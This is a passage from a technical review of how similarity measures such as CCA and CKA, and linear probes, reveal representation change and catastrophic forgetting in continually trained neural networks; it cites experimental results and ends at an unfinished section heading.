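Because CCA can weight the neurons arbitrarily, applying any invertible linear map to the activations leaves the score unchanged, even if the map stretches one neuron's activations tenfold or shears the whole layer. A good argument for this invariance is that the next layer could undo any such map by applying its inverse, so the map needn't change what the network can compute.

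Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are probe inputs, any measure that is unchanged by invertible linear transformations gives the same score to every representation whose rows are linearly independent. Stretching and shearing can turn any triangle into any other, so with three inputs and two neurons, CCA gives a perfect score to any two representations that don't put the inputs on a line. Image networks often have layers with more neurons than there are images in the probe set.

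CCA can also miss the deletion of the second neuron. The standard formula averages over the dimensions of the smaller representation, which here is the one remaining neuron. Its activity can be predicted perfectly from the original two, so the score is 1.

Two variants try to make CCA less sensitive to directions in which the activations hardly vary. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) discards those directions before it compares anything. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the original activations. Neither did well when Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different random starting weights and asked each measure to match up their layers. For a given layer in one network, the most similar layer in another should be the one at the same depth. The CCA family got this right between 1.4% and 15.1% of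 the time, against 99.3% for the measure that Kornblith and colleagues proposed instead. (The gap was much smaller in transformers, where every measure did reasonably well.)

### Comparing inputs with one another

Their measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), builds on an idea neuroscientists had long used to compare brains. It compares which inputs each network represents as similar, instead of matching neurons. The dot products between every pair of rows of X form a similarity matrix K = XXᵀ. For the triangle, the rows of K are (1, 0, −1), (0, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 2). Rotating the activations leaves K unchanged, because rotating two vectors together does not change their dot product.

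Neuroscientists call this approach representational similarity analysis, and they often fill the matrix with correlations instead of dot products. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) point out in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* that using correlations makes the analysis sensitive to rotation. A correlation subtracts each vector's mean across neurons, and a rotation changes that mean.

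CKA compares the similarity matrices K and L from two checkpoints as follows:

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

HSIC stands for the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, a test statistic for whether two sets of variables are related. n is the number of inputs, tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and H is a matrix that does the centering. The function that fills in K and L is called a kernel. Most studies use the dot product, or linear kernel, and if the columns of X and Y already average zero, the formula shortens to

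CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F · ‖YᵀY‖_F)

CKA is the cosine between the two centered similarity matrices when each is written out as one long list of numbers. For the rotated triangle the lists are identical, so CKA is 1. If we delete the second neuron, L has the rows (1, 0, −1), (0, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 1). The dot product of the two lists is then 5 and their Euclidean lengths are √10 and 2, so CKA is 5/(2√10), or about 0.79, even though half the dimensions are gone.

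Now suppose training kept both neurons but multiplied the second one's activations by ten. A new readout could undo this by dividing that neuron's weight by ten, so no information is lost. CKA would be 0.80, almost the same score it gives when training destroys one of the two neurons' information.

The table lists which changes go unregistered, assuming they are the only difference between the two checkpoints.

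| Measure | Reordered neurons | Rotation | Uniform rescaling | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine or correlation of each input's vector | registered | registered | missed | registered |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | missed | missed | missed if X and Y are scaled first | registered |
| CCA, PWCCA | missed | missed | missed | missed |
| SVCCA | missed | missed | missed | missed if it keeps the same directions |
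| Similarity matrices of correlations | missed | registered | missed | registered |
| Linear CKA | missed | missed | missed | registered |

Projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA) compares two sets of activations by taking a weighted average of their canonical correlations. Kornblith and colleagues classify it as not invariant to invertible linear maps, because such a map changes the weights. But if the activations of two checkpoints differ only by an invertible linear map, every canonical correlation is 1, so PWCCA is also 1.

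Researchers adopted CKA because neuron 17 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 17 in another network trained separately. CKA ignores rotations of the activations, which is essential for comparing such networks. In two checkpoints of the same network, however, neuron 17 is the same neuron, and the old readout still has a weight attached to it. A rotation between checkpoints can therefore disrupt the old readout without changing the CKA score.

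*Branch-Tuning* (Liu, Zhu and Liu, 2024) defines stability and plasticity as CKA scores. Stability is the CKA on old data between the previous checkpoint and the current one. Plasticity is the CKA on new data between the current network and a second network trained on old and new data together. Only the plasticity comparison needs a measure that is invariant to rotation, because its two networks come from separate training runs.

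Kim and Han (2023), in *On the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma of Class-Incremental Learning*, used CKA to compare the first and last checkpoints on old-class images at each of 50 layer outputs. They treated a high score as a strong sign of low forgetting. But in the rotated triangle, the score is perfect even though the old readout gets every answer wrong. A high score is safer evidence of what the representation contains, which they checked separately by retraining the classification layer.

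### A few large directions decide the score

A layer's activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others. The principal components are the directions of greatest variation, taken in order and at right angles to one another. Kornblith and colleagues showed that linear CKA is a sum over pairs of components, one from each checkpoint, with each pair weighted in proportion to the product of their variances. Components with large variance therefore affect the score much more than those with small variance.

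Suppose a layer has one direction with variance 10 and ten more with variance 1 each. If training removes the ten small ones, the layer loses half its variance and ten of its eleven dimensions. Between the checkpoints before and after training, CKA is still 0.95, and Procrustes distance is 0.59 on a scale of 0 to 2.

*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) traces this difference to the norms the measures use. A close relative of Procrustes distance has nearly the same formula as CKA, but it sums singular values where CKA sums their squares.

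In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) took the last layer of BERT, a language model, and deleted its principal components, starting with the smallest. They counted the change as detectable once a measure showed a bigger difference than it did between two copies of BERT trained from different random seeds. CKA detected the change only after they had deleted 97% of the components. By then, a linear probe's accuracy at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing would get 50%. Procrustes detected it after about 85% of the components were deleted, with the probe at 70%, and PWCCA after about 55%, with the probe at 75%.

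These numbers look worse than they would for checkpoints because the baseline is the difference between networks trained from different seeds, which can be large. A study of drift could use a much smaller baseline, such as the change from continuing to train on the old task for the same number of steps. The order of the three measures might also differ with another baseline, but CKA came last because of its formula, which a different baseline would not change.

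Small changes are also hard to detect with CKA, because it is the cosine of an angle, and the cosine of a small angle is very close to 1. *AttnDiff* (2026), which uses CKA to recognize language models that derive from one another, proves that if the centered similarity matrix changes by a fraction ε, CKA falls by at most 2ε². A 10% change can therefore lower the score by at most 0.02, so a score of 0.98 is less reassuring about drift than it sounds. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) derives the same second-order behavior and counts it as an advantage, because it makes CKA insensitive to minor noise. Converting the score to an angle makes high scores easier to tell apart. A CKA of 0.99 is an angle of about 8 degrees, and 0.95 is about 18.

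### Outliers, shifts and noise

CKA can also collapse when very little of importance has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, analyzed what happens if the activations of some inputs all move by the same distance c in one direction, while the rest stay where they are. As c grows, CKA between the original and the altered version approaches

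ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖mean of S‖² / (mean of ‖x‖²) · √D

S is the smaller of two groups, the inputs whose activations moved and the inputs whose activations did not, and ρ is the fraction of inputs in S. D, the participation ratio, estimates how many dimensions the activations effectively use. With a single outlier among 10,000 inputs, ρ/(1 − ρ) is about 0.0001. If the outlier's activation began with a typical length and the layer uses 100 effective dimensions, the limit is about 0.001, even though the other 9,999 activations have not changed.

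In that same case, the outlier would have to move about 32 typical activation lengths, in a direction the other inputs don't use, to bring CKA down to 0.7, and about 100 to bring it down to 0.1. Davari and colleagues noted that the distance needed was relatively large. Moving a whole group of points lowers CKA over a much shorter distance. Davari and colleagues sampled 10,000 points from each of two cubes in 1,000 dimensions and moved one cube relative to the other. Nothing changed within either cube, and the cubes stayed apart, but CKA soon fell below 0.2. They also took activations from an image network and moved those for some of the inputs in a direction that crossed no class boundary. CKA dropped to around 0, but the same linear classifier could still classify both versions with over 90% accuracy.

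Davari and colleagues added these shifts by hand, so their experiments show how CKA responds to a shift but not how often shifts occur. There is some evidence that shifts occur in ordinary networks. Earlier work, which they cite, found that a few dominant inputs caused a pattern of high CKA across the later layers of very large networks.

Adding strong, task-irrelevant noise to one of two identical representations can also push their CKA down to roughly √(k/P) or less, where k is the number of dimensions the original uses and P is the number of inputs, according to *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025). For 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, that is 0.1. Duplicated neurons can lower CKA too. Suppose one network has 100 copies of neuron A and one of neuron B, another has one of A and 100 of B, and the two neurons' activations are uncorrelated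 and equally variable. A linear readout could compute the same outputs from either network, but their CKA is 0.02. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that the score can go to zero in such cases, and proposes a "canonical" CKA that removes the effect of duplication before comparing the networks. This version is too new to have been tested much on real checkpoints.

### Too few inputs

The opposite error, a high score for unrelated representations, occurs when the layer has many more neurons than the probe set has inputs. Random vectors in a very high-dimensional space are almost at right angles to one another. The similarity matrix of random activations therefore has large values on its diagonal, where each input is compared with itself, and values near zero elsewhere, so any two such matrices look alike.

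Murphy and colleagues give an approximate formula for the CKA of two sets of random data, which reduces to p/(p + N + 1) when both have p neurons and N inputs. Random data with 512 neurons would score about 0.05 with 10,000 inputs and 0.84 with 100. The final stage of ResNet-18 has 25,088 activations for a full-sized image, so random data of that size would score 0.96 even with 1,000 images. Real activations use far fewer dimensions than they have neurons, which makes this bias smaller, but it is hard to tell from the score how much remains.

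The standard correction, debiased CKA, removes the contribution of the diagonal. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) uses such an estimator, which also allows CKA to be computed in small batches without holding a whole dataset's activations in memory. Debiased scores run from −1 to 1 and average around 0 for unrelated data. When Murphy and colleagues compared image networks with human brain recordings, ordinary CKA gave high scores even after they shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the images. Debiased CKA gave about zero for the shuffled recordings and a small positive score for the correctly ordered ones.

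Shuffling is just as useful for comparing checkpoints. If CKA between two checkpoints is 0.8 and shuffling the order of the inputs in one of them only lowers it to 0.6, much of the score has nothing to do with how the network treats particular inputs. Si and Qin applied the uncorrected CKA formula to all the activations in a stage, so their scores may be somewhat inflated.

Debiasing removes the inflation but not the random error from a small sample. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that comparisons between image models stabilized at about 10,000 images for linear CKA and 30,000 for CKA with a narrow RBF kernel, which counts only the closest inputs as similar. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) shows that CKA variants with different kernels, estimators and scoring rules give different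 numbers on the same synthetic data, so a CKA of 0.8 in one paper and 0.7 in another may not reflect a real difference.

### Activations and behavior

We ultimately want to know whether the network's behavior changes when the score does. The evidence is mixed, and some of it is quite poor.

Ding and colleagues assembled groups of networks that differed in known ways and calculated the rank correlation between each measure's distances and the differences in performance. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the distances and the performance differences were in the same order. When the representations came from different depths of BERT, the correlations for CKA and Procrustes were between 0.86 and 0.91, and PWCCA's was somewhat lower. When the differences came from deleted components, the correlation was 0.75 for CKA, 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.87 for PWCCA.

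The correlations were much lower when Ding and colleagues compared copies that differed only in their random seeds and tested them on unusual inputs. On one such test, where accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%, the correlations were 0.46 for CKA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.57 for PWCCA. On others, including tests of how a language model handles antonyms and numbers, no measure had a correlation above 0.25.

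Davari and colleagues then showed that CKA scores can change a lot while performance barely changes. They retrained a small image network to produce patterns of CKA scores they chose between its layers, while keeping its outputs the same. They could make every layer look nearly identical to every other, or make the grid of scores form a picture of a Christmas tree or a goblin. Accuracy was originally 85.9% and stayed above 85% in all these cases. Ordinary training wouldn't produce such pictures, and Davari and colleagues say they don't mean to cast doubt on the measure in general, but their finding shows that a CKA score isn't proof of how a network behaves.

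High CKA scores can mislead even without manipulation. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained on correctly labeled images, one trained to memorize random labels and one with no training at all. Their early layers had fairly high CKA with one another, though their filters looked completely different. This is probably because early layers still mostly reflect which raw images resemble each other, which is the same for every network. A drop in CKA can also mislead. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) fitted maps from one network's activations to another's and found that a map could preserve performance while markedly lowering CKA.

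In newer tests, no measure has consistently come out best. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, found only a handful of studies that had checked these measures against behavior, and different studies favored different measures. In *ReSi* (2025), Klabunde, Wald and colleagues ran 24 measures through six tests on language, image and graph networks (graph networks process data made of nodes and links). Two tests checked whether a measure tracked differences in accuracy or outputs. The other four checked whether it could distinguish networks trained in deliberately different ways, or layers at different depths. CKA came first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Procrustes was consistently in the top half. The best measure for images was Jaccard similarity, which measures how much each input's nearest neighbors overlap between the two representations.

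A similarity measure can rank well overall and still correlate weakly with differences in behavior. In one of the language experiments, CKA had a correlation of −0.06 with differences in accuracy and 0.48 with differences in the probabilities the models gave to each answer. The benchmark again compared separately trained models, not successive checkpoints, and examined only the last hidden layer, so its rankings are a rough guide for drift.

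### Choosing a measure

An old readout depends on particular directions in activation space, so a measure that ignores rotation is a poor way to tell whether the readout will still work. Cosine similarity is better, though it is also affected by movement in directions the readout never uses. Running the old readout on the new activations is better still and takes no more effort.

Procrustes distance is well suited to testing whether the layer still arranges the old inputs in the same way, apart from a rotation. It gives more weight to low-variance directions than CKA does, and its formula is easy to interpret. Whether to scale the activations first depends on whether their size matters for the comparison. Klabunde and colleagues tested two Procrustes measures that differ only in this step and found that they detected noticeably different things.

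CKA is a reasonable summary of coarse structure, such as whether the classes of an old task still form the same groups, and it can compare networks or layers of different widths. It should be debiased and computed on a large probe set, with a shuffled control. Plotting the activations helps check that a few outliers aren't responsible for a low score. CCA needs many more inputs than neurons, and even then it measures only how well linear maps can relate the two representations. It doesn't show whether the directions that matter for the old task have survived, which a linear probe tests directly.

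Cosine similarity and CKA together can narrow down how a layer has changed. Low cosine similarity with high CKA, which Si and Qin found in networks that rehearsed old examples, suggests that the layer's activations have rotated or shifted as a whole but kept most of the relations among inputs. If both are low, either those relations have changed too, or a shift or noise has lowered CKA. Computing Procrustes distance with and without the most extreme inputs can help distinguish these cases.

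## Testing what the old features can still do

CKA and similar metrics measure how much a layer has changed, but not whether the change matters for a particular task. A more direct test is to train a new readout on the later checkpoint's features and measure its performance on the old task.

Researchers first freeze every weight in the checkpoint. They run the old task's training images through it, record the activations of one layer (usually the last one before the readout), and train a linear classifier to predict the labels from those activations. They then score this classifier, the linear probe, on old-task images that played no part in its training. Doing this at two checkpoints, one saved right after the old task and one saved later, gives two losses to compare:

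loss with the old readout = A₁ − A₂

loss with new readouts = P₁ − P₂

A₁ and A₂ are the original readout's accuracy at the two checkpoints, and P₁ and P₂ are the accuracies of probes trained at each. The drop in probe accuracy, P₁ − P₂, estimates how much information about the old task the layer has lost. Subtracting it from the drop in readout accuracy, A₁ − A₂, gives an estimate of readout misalignment.

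In the rotated triangle from the previous section, for example, a new readout of (0, 1) gets all three answers right again, so the whole loss comes from misalignment. If training had instead silenced the second neuron, and the old task had needed that neuron's values, no linear readout could have recovered them.

In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) applied the test to a ResNet trained on Split CIFAR-10 as two tasks of five classes. Accuracy on the first task fell from about 85% to 63.6% after training on the second, but probe accuracy on the network's last block fell only from 85.8% to 80.1%. Of the roughly 21 points lost, fewer than six came from the representation and about 16 from misalignment. Earlier measurements on the same setup gave a CKA of 0.22 for that block, which suggests that its representation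 had changed greatly, yet it still separated the first five classes nearly as well as before.

How far a layer can move before the old readout fails depends on the direction. A head for ten classes has ten weight vectors, which between them pick out at most ten directions in a layer that may have hundreds. Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2023), in *Keep Moving*, split each change in activation into the part that lies along those directions, which they call the readout's range, and the rest, its null space. A change in the null space cannot alter the old outputs, however large it is. (Adding 5 to the second neuron of the triangle, when the readout gives that neuron no weight, is a change of this kind.)

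A probe's accuracy is hard to analyze mathematically because it depends on training a classifier. Kim, Kim and Sohn (2025), in *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning*, proposed a stand-in called representation discrepancy:

D = min over T of max over x of ‖h₁(x) − T h₂(x)‖

Here h₁(x) and h₂(x) are the representations of an old-task input x at the two checkpoints, and T is any linear map. If D is small, applying T and then the old readout to the new representation gives nearly the old outputs, so a probe cannot have lost much accuracy. A large D is less informative, because D also counts changes in features that the old task did not need. Kim, Kim and Sohn proved an upper limit on D that rises as the network learns more tasks and then levels off. Like CCA, D is of little use when a layer has more neurons than there are inputs.

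### What a probe takes for granted

A probe needs labeled data from the old tasks, which a network learning in sequence is normally not supposed to have. That is acceptable for a diagnosis, but the probe's accuracy is not what the network could achieve on its own. A smaller amount of old data may still be enough to recover some of the lost accuracy. On Split CIFAR-100, which has ten tasks of ten classes each, Davari, Asadi and colleagues trained a network with a loss that pulls images of the same class together. After the last task, they averaged the representations of five images from each old class and assigned every test image to the nearest average. This scored 48.0% on the first task, while an ordinarily trained network using its old head scored 20.8%.

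Probing also assumes that a linear classifier can read the information. A layer could separate two classes with a curved boundary that a linear probe would miss, and the test would then overstate how much information was lost.

Researchers worry more about the opposite error. A probe learns from the old data, so it can pick out classes that the network never learned. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports an example from machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen training data from a model. A reference network trained from scratch without one class never predicted that class, but a probe on its representation recognized the class 45% of the time, using features learned for other classes.

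*Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (Trivedi and Melwani, 2026) has the same problem but doesn't treat it as one. Trivedi and Melwani trained a ResNet-18 on ten tasks from Split CIFAR-100 with no protection against forgetting. Accuracy on the first task fell from 54.8% to zero, while probes on the last layer fell only from 61.6% to 46.8%, so they concluded that forgetting is mainly a failure to access what the network has learned. But a probe on the network's first block scored 66.7% at the end, well above the 54.8% the whole network scored just after learning the task. They suggest that later training refined the early features, but the same probe had already scored 64.5% at the start, so the improvement was small. A simpler explanation is that a classifier trained on general-purpose features can do this task fairly well, whether or not the network remembers it.

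Their results also show that a probe's score depends on how it is trained. A second new linear head on the same frozen network reached 41.5%, five points below the probe on the last layer. Before any forgetting, the probe already beat the original readout by nearly seven points, so the comparison needs P₁ as well as P₂.

### Does the network learn anything new?

Researchers can use the same tool to look for the opposite failure, a network so stable that its features stop improving. Kim and Han did this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained a ResNet-18 on 500 classes, then on the other 500 in five steps of 100, with 20 stored images for every old class. At each checkpoint they froze the network and trained a new readout on the full training data for all 1,000 classes, including those the network had not yet seen. A network that keeps learning useful features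 should score higher at each step.

They compared plain training with seven published methods. Six of these (iCaRL, LUCIR, AANet, POD, AFC and SSIL) use some form of distillation to hold the network close to its previous checkpoint. The seventh, DER, freezes the existing network at each step and adds a complete new one beside it.

| Method | New readout, after 500 classes | New readout, after all steps | Ordinary accuracy, after all steps |
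|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 60.4% | 52.2% | 31.5% |
| iCaRL | 61.8% | 53.9% | 17.2% |
| LUCIR | 62.1% | 62.8% | 41.0% |
| AANet | 62.5% | 62.8% | 43.3% |
| POD | 62.9% | 62.6% | 58.6% |
| AFC | 62.9% | 62.9% | 59.0% |
| SSIL (different class order) | 62.5% | 63.5% | 59.8% |
| DER | 60.0% | 66.9% | 63.8% |
| Frozen after 500 classes | 62.9% | 62.9% | 60.5% |
| Trained on all classes together | 60.4% | 70.8% | 70.8% |

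Plain training damaged the features. The five distillation methods kept them almost exactly as useful as they had been after the first 500 classes, but did not improve them. When Kim and Han broke the scores down by step, AFC's accuracy on each group of classes hardly changed, while LUCIR and AANet improved a little on new classes and then lost the gain at the next step. A plot of images from the last 100 classes showed that, under four of these methods, most images had nearly the same representation before and after the network trained on those classes.

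The "frozen" row is Kim and Han's own demonstration. They trained the network on the first 500 classes, then kept its features fixed and trained only the readout weights for the new classes at each step. This used about 10 passes through the data per step instead of 90 to 120, and no stored images. The frozen network still beat every other method except DER.

Ordinary accuracy did not reveal this because it depends on both the features and the readout. LUCIR and AFC finished 18 points apart but were level when given new readouts, so the difference lay in their original readouts. Researchers also often report the average accuracy over all the tests, which favors networks that change little because the original 500 classes make up the whole of the first test and still half of the last. On that average the frozen network scored 67.2%, ahead of AFC's 66.4%. A separate score for the newest classes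 would have shown the problem. *PASS++* (2024) reports one for CIFAR-100, where a competing method, SSRE, had a good overall average but scored only 44.3% on the last five classes, against 78.8% for PASS++.

In this setup, however, even perfect plasticity would add only about ten points, because features learned from half of ImageNet already support 60% accuracy on all of it, and features learned from the whole support about 71%. Kim and Han therefore repeated the test with a network that began with 100 classes and learned 100 more at each of nine steps. Training on all classes together raised the retrained-readout score from about 35% to 70.8%, and DER reached 64.8%, but AFC only went from 42.1% to 48.8%. In another variation, they made the tasks less alike by applying a different kind of corruption, such as noise or blur, to the images at each step. DER gained 12 points and AFC gained 1.3.

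### Frozen transformers

A frozen network is a stronger baseline when it has been pretrained. Most recent work starts from a vision transformer already trained on a large image collection, so its features are general before the first task begins. *Revisiting Class-Incremental Learning with Pre-Trained Models* (2023) tests SimpleCIL, a baseline that does no training on the new tasks. It uses the frozen network's average representation of each class's images as that class's readout weights, and it was competitive with methods that did train. *An Empirical Analysis of Forgetting in Pre-trained Models with Incremental Low-Rank Updates* (2024) cites a similar result for a classifier that assigns images to the nearest class average, and *Reflecting on the State of Rehearsal-free Continual Learning with Pretrained Models* (2024) describes methods that adapt the network to the first task only and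 then just align the readout.

These results repeat the success of Kim and Han's frozen network, but the explanation is different. Their network had been trained on 500 classes of the same dataset, while a transformer's pretraining may already have covered most of what the benchmark contains. Adapting to the first task alone can also fail badly. *Advancing Analytic Class-Incremental Learning through Vision-Language Calibration* (2026) reports that a transformer adapted this way reached 90.6% accuracy on a sequence of ten tasks but 3.4% on a sequence of 20. It attributes this to features tuned to a narrow first task, which no longer capture the differences that later tasks depend on.

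The evidence conflicts on whether good pretrained features survive further training. In *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023) took a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it on small tasks drawn from nearly the same images. Its probe scores began high and quickly fell. In *Heads collapse, features stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) found almost no loss in probe accuracy for a pretrained transformer and a pretrained ResNet-50, but they replayed some old examples during training. The replay, the larger networks, or both may explain the difference.

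### The case that most of the loss is in the readout

For networks trained from scratch, researchers disagree about how to interpret a probe that scores well after severe forgetting. Davari, Asadi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ten tasks from Split CIFAR-100. It scored 82.2% on the first task just after learning it. After the tenth task, its old head scored 20.8% on the first task, where guessing would get 10%, but a probe scored 64.8%. If a probe would also have scored about 82% just after the first task, damage to the representation accounts for 17 of the 61 points lost, and misalignment between the old head and the representation accounts for the other 44.

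Methods that reduce forgetting showed smaller gains on the probe than on the old head. Replay with 20 stored images per class put the old head 40 points ahead of plain training, but the probe only 11 points ahead. Making the network four times as wide barely changed the old head's score (21.2%) but raised the probe's to 70.5%, a benefit that would be missed by measuring only the old head.

In *Diagnosing Catastrophe*, Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2023) examined the kind of misalignment involved. They trained a four-layer image network on CIFAR-10 and then on ten tasks from CIFAR-100, adding a new head for each task. After every stage, they trained probes for every task. Probe accuracy fell much less than the old heads' accuracy. They then used a Procrustes transformation, which here could also shift and uniformly rescale the representations, to align each task's later representations with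 those recorded just after the network learned the task. Applying the old heads to the aligned representations closed about half the gap between the old heads and the probes. The other half therefore came from changes to the shape of the representation that a new linear readout could still compensate for.

Replay protects the features more readily than the readout. Lanzillotta and colleagues call the loss at the old readout shallow forgetting and the loss at the probe deep forgetting. They found that a small store of old examples prevented most deep forgetting, while shallow forgetting disappeared only when the store approached the full old dataset. The gap was larger when tasks shared one head than when each had its own. They attribute it to long training, which squeezes the few stored examples of a class almost to a single point. Many boundaries separate such points perfectly, but the rest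 of the class is more spread out, and the boundary the readout learns often cuts through it. Davari, Asadi and colleagues' results fit this. Going from five stored images per class to 20 raised the old head's first-task accuracy from 52.1% to 61.3%, but the probe's only from 74.2% to 76.0%.

### Counting the loss against the gain

Hess and colleagues object that these comparisons start from the wrong zero. An untrained head scores at chance, so everything the old head can do, it learned during the task. A probe may already do well before the network trains on the task, thanks to features from earlier tasks. They therefore measure the loss as a share of what the network gained:

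relative forgetting = (accuracy after the task − accuracy later) / (accuracy after the task − accuracy before the task)

Suppose that an old head's accuracy on a five-class task is 20% before training on it, 86% just after and 25% later, while probes at the same three points score 70%, 86% and 71%. The head has lost 61 points and the probe only 15, but both have lost nearly all of their gain from training, 92% for the head and 94% for the probe.

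To see how real networks behave, they split MiniImageNet, a set of 100 ImageNet classes at low resolution, into 20 tasks of five classes. They trained a ResNet-18 on 19 of the tasks in order and repeated the experiment with five different splits. For all but the first few tasks, the representation lost nearly all of its gain, at least as large a share as the old head lost. The clearest exception was the first task, whose relative forgetting levelled off after one or two further tasks.

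When a probe can still do an old task, the features it uses may not have come from training on that task. For each of the first nine tasks, Hess and colleagues trained another network on the same sequence with that task left out. Right after the task, the network that had trained on it scored 12 to 23 points higher in probe accuracy. By the end of the sequence, the lead had shrunk to between 0.1 and 2.3 points, mostly within the margin of error. For the first task, it fell from 23.4 points to 0.1. Probes could still do the old tasks reasonably well, but about as well on networks that had never trained on them.

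A separate measurement by Lanzillotta and colleagues supports the same conclusion. For each class not currently in training, they measured how far its average representation extended along the last-layer directions that separate the current classes. Without replay, this value fell to nearly zero for old classes soon after a new task began, as it was for classes the network had not yet seen. Any information a probe can still read about the old classes must therefore lie mainly in other directions. Their theory predicts that weight decay steadily erodes the signal in those directions.

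### What would settle it

Much of the disagreement arises because the two groups asked different questions. Davari, Asadi and colleagues asked how useful the representation still is for an old task, and found it fairly useful. Hess and colleagues asked how much of what the network learned from that task remains, and found very little. These findings can both be true of the same network. Davari, Asadi and colleagues' main figures are also for the first task, on which Hess and colleagues found the least relative forgetting, and the 64.8% is not compared with the score of a network that skipped that task. A score of 62% for such a network would mean the representation had kept little that was specific to the first task, while 40% would mean it had kept a lot.

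Anthes and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with this, because they did check what a probe could do before each task. Earlier features helped, but probe accuracy jumped when the network trained on the task and stayed above its earlier level through the stages that followed. They took this as evidence that the newly learned features had survived. Later tasks may also have kept improving the features in general, as Hess and colleagues observed for a task their network never trained on. Separating the two explanations requires a network that skips the task. The effects may also be smaller in shorter sequences like Anthes and colleagues', as Hess and colleagues found on CIFAR-100.

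An experiment to settle the matter would measure four probe scores for each old task: before the network trains on it, just after, at the end of the sequence, and at the end for a network that skipped the task. It would cover short and long sequences, with and without pretraining. Even then, comparing the network with one that skipped the task could not show whether it had kept a shared feature all along or had lost it and relearned it from a later task.

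Losing the features specific to each task also hurts performance on other tasks. Hess and colleagues saved a copy of their network after every task and trained a probe on the joined representations of all the copies. The copies had learned only what the ordinary network had learned, but together they forgot none of it. On the one task that no copy had trained on, the joined representation's probe accuracy rose 27.4% over its level after the first task, compared with only 9.3% for the ordinary network. The joined representation is much larger, which by itself makes probing easier, so they compressed it to the size of a single network's. It then did slightly worse, but still clearly better than the ordinary network.

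## Which layers change, and when

Most of the probes in the last section measure a network's final layers, and only at the end of a task. Other layers change by different amounts, and representations can change a lot between the end of one task and the end of the next.

### Three tests of where the change is

Ramasesh and colleagues looked for the source of forgetting in three kinds of image network, VGG, ResNet and DenseNet. In VGG, each layer passes its activations only to the next, while ResNet and DenseNet also have skip connections that carry activations past some layers to later ones. On Split CIFAR-10, the networks learned to classify airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer, and then the other five classes, with a separate head for each task. In another setup, built from CIFAR-100, both tasks required sorting images into the same broad groups, such as trees and vehicles, but with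 different examples of each. The first task might show maples and bicycles, and the second willows and motorcycles.

The researchers first used CKA to compare each block of layers before and after training on the second task. In all three networks the early blocks barely changed and the late ones changed a lot. But the activations of a late layer depend on its own weights and on every layer below it, so we can't tell from a low CKA score where the change started. We also can't tell whether the change did any harm.

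Freezing the lowest layers during the second task, while the other layers kept learning, hardly reduced accuracy on that task. Even when the CKA score is high, small changes in the early layers could be essential for learning the new task, and this result rules that out. Because freezing tests only plasticity, it can't show which changes hurt the old task.

To test which layers cause forgetting, Ramasesh and colleagues trained a network on two tasks, returned some layers to the weights they had at the end of the first task, and measured first-task accuracy again. Resetting the highest layers recovered much of the lost accuracy, but resetting the same number of the lowest layers did not. The restored high layers could still use input from lower layers that had trained on the second task, so the changes in those lower layers were mostly harmless. The failure of the low-layer reset is weaker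 evidence, because the restored layers fed their output into higher layers that had since changed.

The researchers also trained a new linear classifier for the first task on activations from all the blocks together.

| First-task accuracy on Split CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second task | 86.9% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| After the second task | 47.5% | 59.2% | 58.8% |
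| After the second task, new classifier on all blocks | 80.2% | 75.9% | 79.0% |
| Untrained network, new classifier on all blocks | 44.7% | 42.0% | 54.3% |

Such a classifier relied mainly on the final blocks before the second task and gave more weight to earlier blocks afterwards. The untrained network shows that the number of activations alone doesn't explain the recovery. But without a network trained on the second task and not the first, we can't tell how much comes from general features.

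### Steadying the late layers

If the late layers cause most of the forgetting, methods that reduce forgetting might be expected to act there. Ramasesh and colleagues tried replay and elastic weight consolidation, a well-known form of weight anchoring that adds a penalty to the new task's loss:

L = L_new + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, Fᵢ is an estimate of how much the network's answers on the old task depend on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Raising λ, or replaying a larger share of old data, reduced both the change in representations and the forgetting. The effect was strongest in the late layers. Neither method specifically targets those layers, so this is decent support for the reset result.

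A network doesn't necessarily have to keep its late layers still to avoid forgetting. In one experiment, the researchers froze a network's features and rotated the second task's features to right angles with the first task's. The readout weights moved a long way, yet the network forgot nothing. The researchers present this as a case where the higher layers tolerate arbitrarily large changes, but the change was in the last layer's weights, while the features of the old inputs stayed fixed. A network could also tolerate large changes in its activations if they lie in directions the old readout ignores, but this experiment doesn't test that.

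### Does the pattern hold up?

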